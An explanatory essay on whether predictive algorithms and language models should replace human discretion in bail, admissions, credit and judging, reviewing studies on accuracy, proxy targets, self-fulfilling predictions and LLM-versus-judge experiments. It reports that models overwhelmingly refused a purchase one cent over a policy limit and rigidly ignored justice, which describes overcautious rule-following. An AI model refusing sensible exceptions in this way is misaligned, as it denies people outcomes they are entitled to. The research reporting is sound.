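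This counts against the usual form of the Awful Human Argument. Even if several of a court's judges make demonstrable mistakes, automating all their decisions could make the results worse. An advocate would have a stronger case for automating only the decisions those judges get wrong, provided the court can identify them in advance.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a way to identify cases in which a person has information that the model lacks. They sort cases into groups whose members the model cannot usefully tell apart. Suppose that half the patients in one group have a collapsed lung, and that the model can do no better than chance at identifying them. A doctor who is right about 60 per cent of the group adds information, even if the model is more accurate than the doctor across all patients. In their study of chest X-rays, groups where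 doctors could add something made up nearly 30 per cent of patients. They deliberately chose a task in which the diagnosis does not affect whether the patient has the disease. In bail it would be much harder to check whether the judge was right, because no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

### Can members of the public do as well?

Another way to compare people with a machine is to give volunteers old cases and ask them to predict what happened next. The outcomes are already known, and the volunteers have no reason to consider anything except accuracy.

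Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, recruited 400 people online, showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that many American courts use. Critics of risk scores could reasonably ask why a court should pay for a tool that is only slightly more accurate than people recruited online.

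Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms did better than people on three other sets of cases. The gap was especially large when volunteers did not find out after each answer whether they were right.

The feedback Dressel and Farid gave their volunteers amounts to training. After a few dozen cases, a volunteer has a rough idea of how many defendants reoffend and whether, for example, age matters more than the current charge. Judges get no comparable feedback. News of a new offence may arrive months later or go to a different court, and judges never learn whether someone who stayed in jail would have reoffended. Selective labels therefore limit what judges can learn from experience, as well as what researchers can learn about judges.

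The volunteers also had the advantage of seeing a few relevant facts in the same format every time, whereas judges face police reports, victims' statements and a defendant standing in front of them. The experiments suggest that people can predict reoffending about as well as a simple tool if someone selects the facts and tells them whether their predictions were right. This supports better procedures for human decision-makers, but it does not show that judges already match the tools.

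### How accurate are the tools in use?

An accuracy of 65 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how common the outcome is. If only 5 per cent of defendants reoffend, a model that predicts that nobody will reoffend is 95 per cent accurate but useless for identifying those who will.

Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve, or AUC. If one defendant who missed court and one who attended are picked at random, the AUC is the probability that the tool gave the higher score to the one who missed court, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. The curve plots the share of defendants who missed court that the tool correctly flags against the share of those who attended that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold.

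Desmarais and colleagues (2021), whose review Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. So in 100 such pairs, the tools would rank between 27 and 36 the wrong way round. The imaginary bail model used earlier to explain thresholds has an AUC of about 0.79, so the trade-off between the two kinds of error is generally harsher for real tools than that table suggests.

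The AUC does not measure calibration, which is how accurate the probabilities themselves are. If a tool doubled every defendant's estimated risk, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a court with a threshold of 25 per cent would detain many more people than it intended. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report calibration.

A tool's AUC does not show that the tool beats a judge, because nobody has calculated the judge's AUC. The tool's AUC is also usually calculated from released defendants only.

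The favourable results from New York do not fill this gap, because courts mostly use different and much simpler tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use for this kind of prediction, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, adds up points for nine factors. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, its recommendations produced more false positives than judges deciding alone. More sophisticated software may not help much, because the evidence is mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest this is because the inputs are so few: age, criminal record, pending charges and perhaps employment.

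### When more data does not help

Giving a model far more data does not always solve the problem. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams competed to predict how American children and their families were doing when the child was about 15. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The six outcomes included the child's school grades, eviction and whether the main carer had lost a job. The organisers tested every entry on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

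Each entry's score was its R², which measures how much a model reduces the squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. A score of 0 means no reduction and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

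The competition had no human forecasters, so it is not evidence that a teacher or social worker would have done better. But it is a reason to doubt a vendor who cites a dataset's size as proof of accuracy.

To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*. They distinguish errors that a better model or more examples could remove from errors that no model could remove using the same information. The teams competed in 2017, and machine learning has improved enormously since then, so the first kind of error may have shrunk. The second kind has not. A model cannot use an event that nobody recorded, or one that happened after the data collection ended. (Experiments that set language models against judges on questions of law test a different ability.)

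### The comparison a buyer should demand

A vendor will usually offer a validation study, which shows how well the tool predicts an outcome, but the buyer needs a comparison with the people who make the decisions now. That comparison should use recent local cases that were not used to build the model, and the vendor should finalize the model before seeing how those cases turned out.

The vendor should set the threshold so that the model approves as many people as the officials did, and report the results in a table like the one for the 100 bail cases. For the people whom only the model would approve, the vendor should give the buyer an estimate, the best and worst possible results, and the number of failures at which the model's advantage disappears. In the bail example that number was five out of ten, and someone who knows the court may have a view on whether that many failures is plausible.

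Some buyers can collect the missing outcomes. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay, at a cost it can calculate in advance. A court has less freedom to experiment with releases, but if it assigns cases to judges at random, it can compare lenient and strict judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues did.

Before anyone sees the results, the officials should write down any goals they have besides preventing the outcomes the tool predicts. Otherwise, a judge who releases defendants because they care for someone may look bad at predicting. The table should also list missed hearings, new arrests and violent offences in separate rows, because a tool can reduce missed hearings without affecting violent offences.

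The test should also include cheaper alternatives, such as a rule based on two or three facts, or officials who get regular feedback on their decisions. Evaluators should also report the results by level of risk, because a model that improves decisions only when the risk is very low or very high may be worth using for those cases, while officials continue to decide the rest.

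## Checking that the machine predicts what the decision is for

In the comparisons so far, somebody had already chosen the outcome to predict, such as a missed hearing or a first-year grade. Institutions rarely want that outcome for its own sake. A court wants public safety, a law school wants good lawyers, and a child protection office wants to find children in danger. No database records any of these, so model builders pick a recorded outcome as a stand-in and make it the target.

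Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, compare the aim and the target of eight systems.

| System | Aim | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Judge pretrial risk | New arrest within two years, or a missed court date | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Find maltreated children | Foster care placement or repeated reports within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
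| HireVue | Find good workers | A measure that varies by industry, such as sales | Interview or job |
| Navigate | Prevent dropout | Varies by school | Which students to help |
| Upstart | Judge creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loan and interest rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Find people at risk | Whether someone assessed the user as high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
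| ImpactPro | Find patients with medical needs | Healthcare costs | Place in a care programme |
| Velogica | Judge life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Policy and price |

The gap is much wider in some rows than in others. A life insurer pays out when a customer dies, so a prediction of death is close to what it needs to know. ImpactPro predicts what patients will cost. A patient who struggles to see a doctor costs less than an equally sick patient who sees one easily, so she gets a lower score and is less likely to get extra care. Facebook's system predicts somebody's judgment of the user rather than an event.

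### The law school and the bar exam

Solove and Matsumi imagine a law school that uses a model to find applicants who will pass the bar exam, which American lawyers generally must do to practise, and then get a lucrative job. They point out that the school could miss people who would struggle with the exam but pass eventually, people who would pass with the right training, and people who would choose public interest work or a career outside law.

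Suppose the school looks up 100 former students. The numbers are invented.

| What happened | Students | By the target | By the school's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed first time, well-paid job | 60 | Success | Success |
| Passed at the second attempt | 15 | Failure | Success |
| Passed, then took low-paid public interest work | 10 | Failure | Success |
| Went into politics or journalism | 5 | Failure | Success |
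| Never passed and never used the degree | 10 | Failure | Failure |

A model that predicted the target perfectly would turn away 30 people the school wanted. The vendor could truthfully report 100 per cent accuracy, but the model would be 70 per cent accurate for the school's purpose. More data would not help, because the model already predicts its target without error.

The school could easily fix part of this by counting anyone who passes within three years, though it would have to wait longer for its data. Accounting for public interest work is harder, because someone has to decide how much a public defender counts relative to a corporate lawyer. And perhaps four of the ten students who never passed would have done so with a good preparatory course. If the school never offered one, it can't learn this from its records, whichever target it chooses.

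### Decisions with no correct answer

Solove and Matsumi distinguish between guilt and punishment. Whether a defendant committed the crime has a correct answer, even if nobody in court knows it. But there is no correct answer to how long a sentence should be, a point they also made when defending inconsistent judges. An accurate prediction of reoffending therefore doesn't make the sentence accurate.

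Solove and Matsumi observe that a university may also want a balance of interests and backgrounds across the whole class it admits. The value of one more economist then depends on how many economists the university has already admitted. A model that scores applicants one at a time cannot take this into account, however well it predicts their grades.

This objection has limits, because a law school can make good use of an estimate of who will pass the bar even if there is no correct answer to who deserves a place. But the school should not describe that estimate as an accurate admissions decision.

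### Predictions that change the outcome

A forecast about a person, unlike a weather forecast, often affects its subject, because somebody acts on it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) calls this influence of predictions on their own targets performativity. It can make a prediction come true or prevent it from coming true.

*The Prediction Society* (Matsumi and Solove, 2025) distinguishes four problems with predictions about people. Models reinforce the patterns in past data, a problem the paper calls fossilization. A person cannot show that a prediction is false before the predicted time arrives. Acting on the prediction can make it impossible to check, as when a court detains a defendant. The action may also cause the predicted event.

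It is hard for one person to prove a prediction about them false, but a model can be tested against what happens to many people. If a lender's model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 10 per cent risk of default and 300 of them default, the model was badly wrong, even though no borrower could have proved it in advance. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar whom Matsumi and Solove thank for comments, reviewed a draft of their article for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. She thinks that mathematical and empirical testing may refute many of the claims made for predictive tools, and she warns against treating their predictions as reliable. She recommends the article as a clear statement of its points, though she says other writers had made most of them before.

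Her doubts about reliability do not make self-fulfilling predictions less worrying, because a bad forecast can also come true. If a manager wrongly believes that an employee will soon leave, and so gives her no training or promotion, the employee may well leave.

Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, measured how often something like this happens with loans. When people apply for credit, lenders check their records, and each check can lower their scores. The rule Duarte and Fonseca studied counts several checks within 14 days as one, so they could compare people whose checks fell just inside that window with people whose checks fell just outside. The rule changed the second group's scores without changing what was in their credit reports.

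One extra counted check lowered scores by five points on average. This had no effect on defaults among people with clean records, but among people with earlier black marks, defaults rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13 per cent of the relationship between scores and defaults in this group is self-fulfilling. So credit scores create some of the defaults they predict among people who were already in difficulty, but they don't do so generally.

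Duarte and Fonseca also show that a scorer may have no reason to prevent these defaults. If the scorer's objective is to separate defaulters from non-defaulters, which is what the AUC measures, the extra defaults make the score look better. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers with low scores default and 5 of 100 with high scores do, which gives an AUC of 0.67. If the low scores then make loans more expensive, and this causes ten more of the low-scoring borrowers to default, the AUC rises to 0.72.

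Forecast accuracy gives the scorer the opposite incentive. If the model estimates each group's default rate correctly both times, its mean squared error rises from about 0.10 to 0.13, because it is harder to predict who will default when 30 per cent of a group do than when 20 per cent do. A buyer whose vendor quotes an AUC from a system already in use should also ask for the mean squared error.

Sometimes a prediction ought to fail. If a school acts on a warning that a student may drop out and keeps the student enrolled, the warning looks wrong. *Social Prediction*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes this point about early warning scores in Wisconsin's public schools.

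Predictions can also mislead when they reflect treatment that patients already receive. Wang and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of returning to hospital for patients with asthma, because doctors were more likely to put these patients in intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care would take that care away from patients with asthma, even though it was the reason for their low scores.

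### Knowing the risk without knowing what would help

Solove and Matsumi complain that people who design and use algorithms rarely ask why a correlation exists. The reason matters a great deal to anyone trying to help people, though it may not matter much to a lender deciding whom to refuse.

Suppose a college has ten tutoring places and a model that perfectly estimates each student's risk of dropping out. Ten students have a 60 per cent risk because they are thinking of moving to another city, and tutoring would not change their minds. Ten others have a 40 per cent risk because they are failing mathematics, and tutoring would halve it. Giving the places to the students with the highest risk would prevent no withdrawals, while giving them to the students who are failing mathematics would prevent two on average. To choose well, the college needs to know how much tutoring would reduce each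 student's risk, which the model does not estimate.

The Allegheny tool has the same problem, with much higher stakes. As Wang and colleagues point out, a family may have a high score because of abuse or because of poverty. Money or practical help might solve the poverty, but a social worker cannot tell from the score which problem the family has.

An institution usually has to try a form of help to learn whether it works, ideally by choosing at random who gets it among people with similar scores. Wang and colleagues note that this takes extra data and sometimes years of waiting, which removes much of the appeal of a model that a buyer can install and use at once.

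### The general case against these systems

Wang and colleagues use these difficulties to argue against what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about the person based on that prediction. A college does this if it selects applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score or uses a model that imitates its admissions officers.

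They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose the eight systems in the table because these were consequential, widespread and documented well enough to study. They argue that such systems have seven recurring flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as with the tutoring places.
- The target may not match the aim.
- The people in the data may differ from the people the model judges. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
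- Events in people's lives are hard to predict. The health technology company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, but a later study found 0.63.
- Error rates may differ between groups in ways that technical changes cannot fix.
- A proper way to contest decisions costs money, which reduces the savings from automation.
- People change their behaviour to suit the measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Under one proposal for allocating kidneys by predicted survival, patients whose kidneys failed earlier would have had a better chance of a transplant, which weakened the incentive to look after them.

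Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise. They found some evidence of every flaw in every system, but that evidence is partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, including all seven for Velogica. They explain that developers often publish too little for a firm finding. Secrecy is a good reason not to buy a product, but it doesn't prove that the product has a particular flaw. The table also records only whether a flaw is present, not how much damage it does.

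Their case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is stronger. The developer knows what the machine was built to predict, has the data and wants the sale, so it can answer these questions far more easily than a defendant or an applicant can.

### How good is the reply?

People use proxies too. Even without a model, admissions officers rely on grades and employers rely on degrees. Johnson and Zhang, whose defence of predictive methods Wang and colleagues discuss, describe how officials write the rules for a welfare programme. The officials start with a vague idea of who is deserving, choose a few facts that seem relevant, divide these into crude categories and seldom test whether the rules achieve anything.

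A model at least has a target that people can inspect. Because cost was part of ImpactPro's design, researchers could show that it used cost as a measure of need. If a committee of doctors had favoured expensive patients out of habit, the mistake would have been much harder to find.

But the builder only has to write down the target, and can leave the aim as vague as before. Some schools, for example, use Navigate to predict enrolment until the next autumn, others graduation within four years, and others graduation at any time. A student who takes five years counts as a failure under the second definition and a success under the third. If a school publishes its choice, people can dispute it, but the school may simply accept whatever the vendor suggests. An agency can also write down and test the aims of a human procedure, so this advantage is not unique to models.

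Some decisions depend mainly on a prediction. In an earlier article, Jon Kleinberg, the first author of the New York bail study, and his co-authors gave the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. You need to know whether it will rain, and the umbrella has no effect on the rain. But Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem in which one can identify the best intervention without also studying the effects of the options.

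If a court can only detain or release a defendant, it knows that detention will prevent a missed hearing. A large part of what it still needs to learn is how likely the defendant is to miss the hearing if released, though it must also weigh the harm of detention. If the court can also send text reminders, it needs to know which defendants would come to court because of a reminder, and the risk score does not contain that information.

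Kleinberg and his colleagues' main example was hip and knee replacement for older Americans. Recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon after the operation gains little from it. Kleinberg's team calculated that giving the riskiest tenth of operations to lower-risk patients instead would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone 38,533 for people who would have survived. Wang and colleagues describe this as getting 80 per cent of the decisions wrong.

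This criticism is too harsh, because other patients would get those operations and would be more likely to live long enough to benefit. Postponing surgery for a group in which about one in five will die within the year may be reasonable. Wang and colleagues' better objection is that the model does not account for who would benefit most or how much risk each patient would accept. They concede that their case is weaker if hospitals use the model only for the riskiest 1 per cent.

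The reply is therefore strongest when an institution has few options, knows what effect each one has, and cares about something close to the recorded event. It is weak when the institution is deciding who deserves something or how to help.

### Writing down the gap

An institution can check the target before it looks at any accuracy figures.

1. Write the aim in one sentence that does not mention data, such as "admit people who will make good use of a legal education".
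2. Write the target exactly as the model uses it, including the time limit and who records the outcome.
3. Take a sample of past cases and ask experienced staff, who should not see the scores, which ones met the aim. Count the cases where their answers and the target disagree, in both directions.
4. State what the institution will do about a high score, what evidence there is that this helps, and how it might change the recorded outcome.
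5. Name the official who accepts the remaining gap, publish the reasons and set a date to look at them again.

It is a bad sign if the vendor chose a target only because the records existed, or if the institution's own staff produce the outcome. For example, social workers who investigate a family because of its score may be more likely to place the child in foster care, and the placement then counts as a correct prediction. Applicants may also be able to raise their scores without becoming more suitable, for instance by copying keywords from a job advertisement into a CV.

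If two targets seem equally reasonable, the vendor should build a model for each and compare the people the two models select. When a college gets very different lists from "graduates within four years" and "graduates at any time", the choice of target determines who gets a place, so the college should make that choice itself.

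## Deciding whether reasons that cannot be counted matter

A model can accurately predict the right outcome and still omit something that matters to the decision. Suppose a man takes a neighbour's car without asking because his daughter has stopped breathing and the nearest ambulance is 40 minutes away. He has an old conviction for theft. The court's database has identical entries for him and for a joyrider with the same old conviction, so a model that uses the database gives both men the same score.

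The fourth premise is that removing discretion takes away nothing the decision needs. Discretion lets a judge respond to clues and to reasons, and only clues can be tested for accuracy. A defendant's talk of leaving the state is a clue that he may miss court, and researchers can check whether judges who use such clues predict any better. The daughter's illness is a reason, because it makes the man less blameworthy even if it doesn't help predict whether he will steal again. Measuring accuracy therefore can't settle whether a court should take it into account.

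### What numbers leave out

Solove and Matsumi take part of their case from the political scientist James Scott, who argued in *Seeing Like a State* that institutions make people easier to administer by simplifying them, a "narrowing of vision" that brings a few features into focus and drops the rest. They also quote the law professor Laurence Tribe, who warned in 1971 that "readily quantifiable variables" could "dwarf those that are harder to measure" in a trial.

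Scott and Tribe describe different losses. Scott's occurs in the court's database, which has no field for why the man took the car, so the reason has no effect on his score. Tribe's can occur even if the judge knows about the daughter, because the judge may give more weight to a score of 8 out of 10 at the top of the file than to a paragraph on page six. Adding a field could bring the reason into the score, but it would not stop a judge from giving the score too much weight.

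Solove and Matsumi's example is the ranking of American law schools by *U.S. News and World Report*. The schools criticized the formula as reductive, and some withheld their data in protest. The magazine kept ranking them, using an even simpler formula.

A clerk with a paper form loses the same facts as a computer, and sometimes a legislature wants the form to leave facts out, such as a defendant's religion. So we still need to ask whether the missing facts were worth having, and whether judges used them when they had them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with a few cues accurately model judges' bail decisions, which suggests that many judges use less of their discretion than its defenders imagine. But if a judge followed a simple pattern in 97 of 100 cases and made a humane exception in the other three, a tree that captured the pattern would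 be 97 per cent accurate and still miss every exception.

### Emotion and exceptions

Solove and Matsumi's second claim is that emotion can improve a decision. They quote the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions are "suffused with intelligence and discernment" and involve an awareness of what is valuable or important. A judge who feels pity for the father has noticed something that matters about the case, and her pity may have made her read page six.

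Emotion can also respond to things that don't matter. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study of juvenile courts in which judges imposed longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. A useful test is whether the judge could state the reason openly and accept it in the next defendant's case. A judge could easily do both with "his daughter could not breathe", but not with "my team lost on Saturday".

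Their third claim is that some decisions need exceptions as well as consistency. A university may want a largely consistent policy with "some swerves for special cases", and Solove and Matsumi say that machines struggle when told to do inconsistent things. But an exception is consistent if the next person with the same reason gets it too. The difficulty is that nobody can list all the good reasons for an exception in advance.

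Lawyers deal with this difficulty by choosing between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles the answer before the case arises. A standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, leaves someone to work out what it requires in each case. Equity here means departing from a rule when following it would be unjust.

Solove and Matsumi concluded that machines could not yet make emotional and moral judgments of this kind, and might never be able to. They wrote in 2023 and 2024, mostly about systems that turn a few recorded facts into a score. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can read the whole file, including the father's statement to the police. It may feel nothing, but we can test whether its decision changes when the file contains a good reason.

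### Language models as judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago ran two such tests by giving models cases that researchers had already given to real judges.

The first was an appeal in an international war crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide it. Across four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with an earlier ruling, or precedent. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants.

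Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared the decisions of 31 of these judges with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Unlike the judges, the model was strongly affected by precedent and not by sympathy. Law students in the same experiment also followed precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to act more like a human judge, but none worked.

The second case was about a car accident. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, in effect asked 61 federal judges to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. They varied where the accident happened, whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, and which side was more sympathetic. One court had to choose the law by applying a rule, and the other by applying a standard. In Posner and Saran's version, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct law every time, while the judges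 did so 52 per cent of the time.

The judges were probably not guessing, although a judge who tossed a coin to choose between the two laws would be right about half the time. An earlier draft by Klerman and Spamann reports that many of them awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap damages. Because the experiment varied which state's law applied, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be right in roughly half the versions.

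Katz and Zamir (2026) provide the most direct test of equity in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They ran six experiments with short written cases in which a legal rule conflicted with justice, and collected about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide on the basis of justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people, and their decisions varied far less than people's did.

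The same rigidity appeared outside the law. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) gave people and models a policy, such as a price limit, and a situation where following it would be silly. People usually allowed a purchase that was one cent over the limit and became stricter as the excess grew. The models overwhelmingly refused the purchase even at one cent over.

### What newer models do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all the models in these experiments. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real criminal cases from 18 countries. Lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One followed the court's actual decision, one applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and one relied on grounds the law did not support. Tu and colleagues checked which judgment was closest to the model's own outcome and sentence. The figures below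 are numbers of cases out of 128, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to rigid application | Closest to unsupported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (a smaller open model) | 70 | 19 | 39 |

The four commercial models usually came close to the court's decision, including its response to the circumstances, so it is hard to argue that machines can't take circumstances into account. When these models missed, they were more often too rigid than too free, although Gemini's 12 misses are too few to show a clear tendency.

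Tu and colleagues did not replicate the earlier experiments, because they did not vary how sympathetic a defendant was while keeping the law the same. The models also had the help of the relevant statutes and comparable past cases. Some may have been trained on these cases, since the recordings were public, though Tu and colleagues changed the names and withheld the outcomes. Coming closest to the court's judgment is also easier than matching it. GPT-5.6 gave exactly the right sentence in 85 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 68 per cent.

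One result supports Scott's argument. Tu and colleagues also built a system around the small Qwen model to help it establish facts and weigh circumstances. When they replaced the audio recordings with written descriptions, the system's average accuracy fell by 24 percentage points, more than twice the loss from removing any other component. The descriptions may have left out tone of voice or some of what people said. Either way, a court that gives a model only a written summary of a hearing may be discarding evidence.

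Other studies find that models can apply standards roughly as people do. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models 25 questions about whether conduct was legally reasonable, and the models' answers generally tracked those of human participants. But agreement with the average person can hide a dispute. One American judge asked ChatGPT whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. If 55 people in 100 would say yes, a model that answers "yes" agrees with the majority but doesn't show that the other 45 disagree. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that such answers leave out the competing interpretations that the case is about.

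A model that answers short questions well may still write a bad judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models attempted the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal board. The examiners found "cardinal errors" in a written judgment and said it would have been disqualified outright. One comment was that the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models may do better, but a busy official is unlikely to read carefully enough to tell whether they do.

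### Why the results cut both ways

The appeal in the war crimes experiment was about a point of law, and whether a lower court got the law right does not depend on whether the defendant is likeable. The defendants' characteristics influenced the judges anyway, but the judges' written reasons never mentioned those characteristics, so nobody could have challenged the influence on appeal. A judge who lowers a sentence and explains why the defendant's background justifies it is showing mercy. The judges' behaviour in the experiment looks more like favouritism, and GPT-4o did better by avoiding it.

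Posner and Saran are more favourable to the judges. In a passage quoted by Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, they call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because people can depart from rules that would produce bad results. They add that GPT-4o decided as the students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges too. This last argument is weak, because professionals may be better than students overall and still have picked up a bad habit, and the dispute is about whether responding to sympathy is a bad habit.

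The car accident case doesn't show mercy either. Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy. The judges who ignored the cap may have believed that injured people should get full compensation, which is a respectable moral view, but a legislature that caps damages has already considered it and decided otherwise. A judge who quietly refuses to apply the cap is overruling the legislature. In this case, following the rule is a virtue, and the models did it better. (Federal judges usually also have clerks to check a technical question like this.)

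Katz and Zamir's results are harder to dismiss. Their cases were about equity, and people considered both law and justice while the models did not. The models could respond to justice when told to, but they did not give each consideration appropriate weight when the instructions named only one. An agency could give fuller instructions about the balance, but it would then have to decide how much injustice to accept for the sake of following a rule, just as a court that sets a bail threshold has to decide how bad a missed hearing is.

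Some critics would object even if a model struck the balance perfectly. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even an accurate prediction of a good judge's decision rests on correlations, such as those between patterns of syntax in legal texts. The father in the stolen car deserves a lighter sentence because of his daughter, and on this view a system that reaches the same result through word patterns has not decided for that reason. Posner raised a similar worry in a 2026 lecture, saying that a model's stated reasons may not drive its decisions (reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

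This is a problem for anyone who wants to appeal, but the war crimes judges also gave reasons that left out what had apparently moved them. For both models and judges, a more reliable check is to change one fact in the file and see whether the decision changes. An agency can run this test on a model thousands of times at little cost, but it could never do that with a judge.

### Is it a mistake to prefer a person?

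Sunstein and Gaffe treat much of the public's reluctance as algorithm aversion. Their definition covers preferring a human when algorithms are known to do better, when nobody knows which does better, and when humans do better. They call the preference an apparent mistake only if algorithms are known to do better, and even then they allow that there might be a good reason to want a human judge in the particular case.

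Sunstein and Gaffe trace the aversion to algorithms to several causes, which deserve different treatment. Some people don't know why algorithms perform well, or believe without evidence that an expert has special knowledge. Better information could change their minds. Many also forgive a person's error more readily than a machine's, which is a mistake if the two errors do equal harm. But people may also want control, or feel moral discomfort with judgment by algorithm. Neither reason has to involve a false belief about accuracy, so showing people error rates will not necessarily resolve their objections.

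They also compare people with algorithms that pursue a specified goal. If a defendant wants the court both to predict his behaviour correctly and to listen to him, a system that only predicts better does not give him everything he wants.

Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, offer evidence that people do want something more. In five three-hour workshops, 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States discussed possible uses of AI in stroke diagnosis, job screening, credit scoring and law enforcement. Participants expected AI to do mechanical tasks well but to handle subjective or morally complex judgments badly. They also valued what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the chance to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system.

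We can't tell how common this view is from sixty people who discussed hypothetical cases in 2019 and had not used today's language models. Negotiation also has a drawback that the person negotiating may not see, because confident, articulate applicants tend to get more out of a flexible official. Still, the wish to negotiate is reasonable, because someone who can explain her circumstances may correct a mistake or supply a fact that nobody thought to record.

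Speaking is of little use if nothing you say can change the result. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the right to be heard requires a decision-maker who is open to persuasion, but not so open that the better advocate always wins. By that standard, listening politely and then applying the rule anyway does not count as a hearing, whether a chatbot or a tired official does it.

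Pruss and Allen (2025) object on political grounds in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. They argue that a court that asks a model what a law means substitutes a prediction of many people's subjective answers for the judgment it is supposed to make itself. Posner also wants a person to decide the closest cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This is a good reason to have a person decide where the law is unsettled and somebody has to answer publicly for the choice, but a much weaker reason to have one check whether a form arrived before the deadline.

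### How much discretion a decision needs

An institution can estimate whether discretion is likely to do more good than harm. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the rule gives an unjust result, *c* the share of those cases that an official would correct, and *f* the share of the remaining cases in which the official would depart from the rule for no good reason. If every mistake is equally bad, discretion helps when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

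Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 cases, the rule is unjust in 10 of them, and officials with discretion would catch 8 of those 10. Discretion makes things worse if officials also wrongly depart from the rule in more than 8 of the other 990 cases, or about 0.8 per cent. If the rule were unjust in 200 cases and officials caught 160, discretion would make things worse only if they wrongly departed from the rule in more than 160 of the other 800, or 20 per cent.

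To estimate *e*, the institution can give a sample of full case files to two experienced reviewers who work separately. Each marks the cases where the rule would give an unjust result and writes down why. Cases where both give the same reason are the strongest evidence that the rule needs an exception. Cases that only one reviewer marks may reflect a difference in values, which the institution should discuss before it automates anything. The reviewers' reasons also show whether someone could have listed the exceptions in advance.

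| | Exceptions are rare | Exceptions are common |
|---|---|---|
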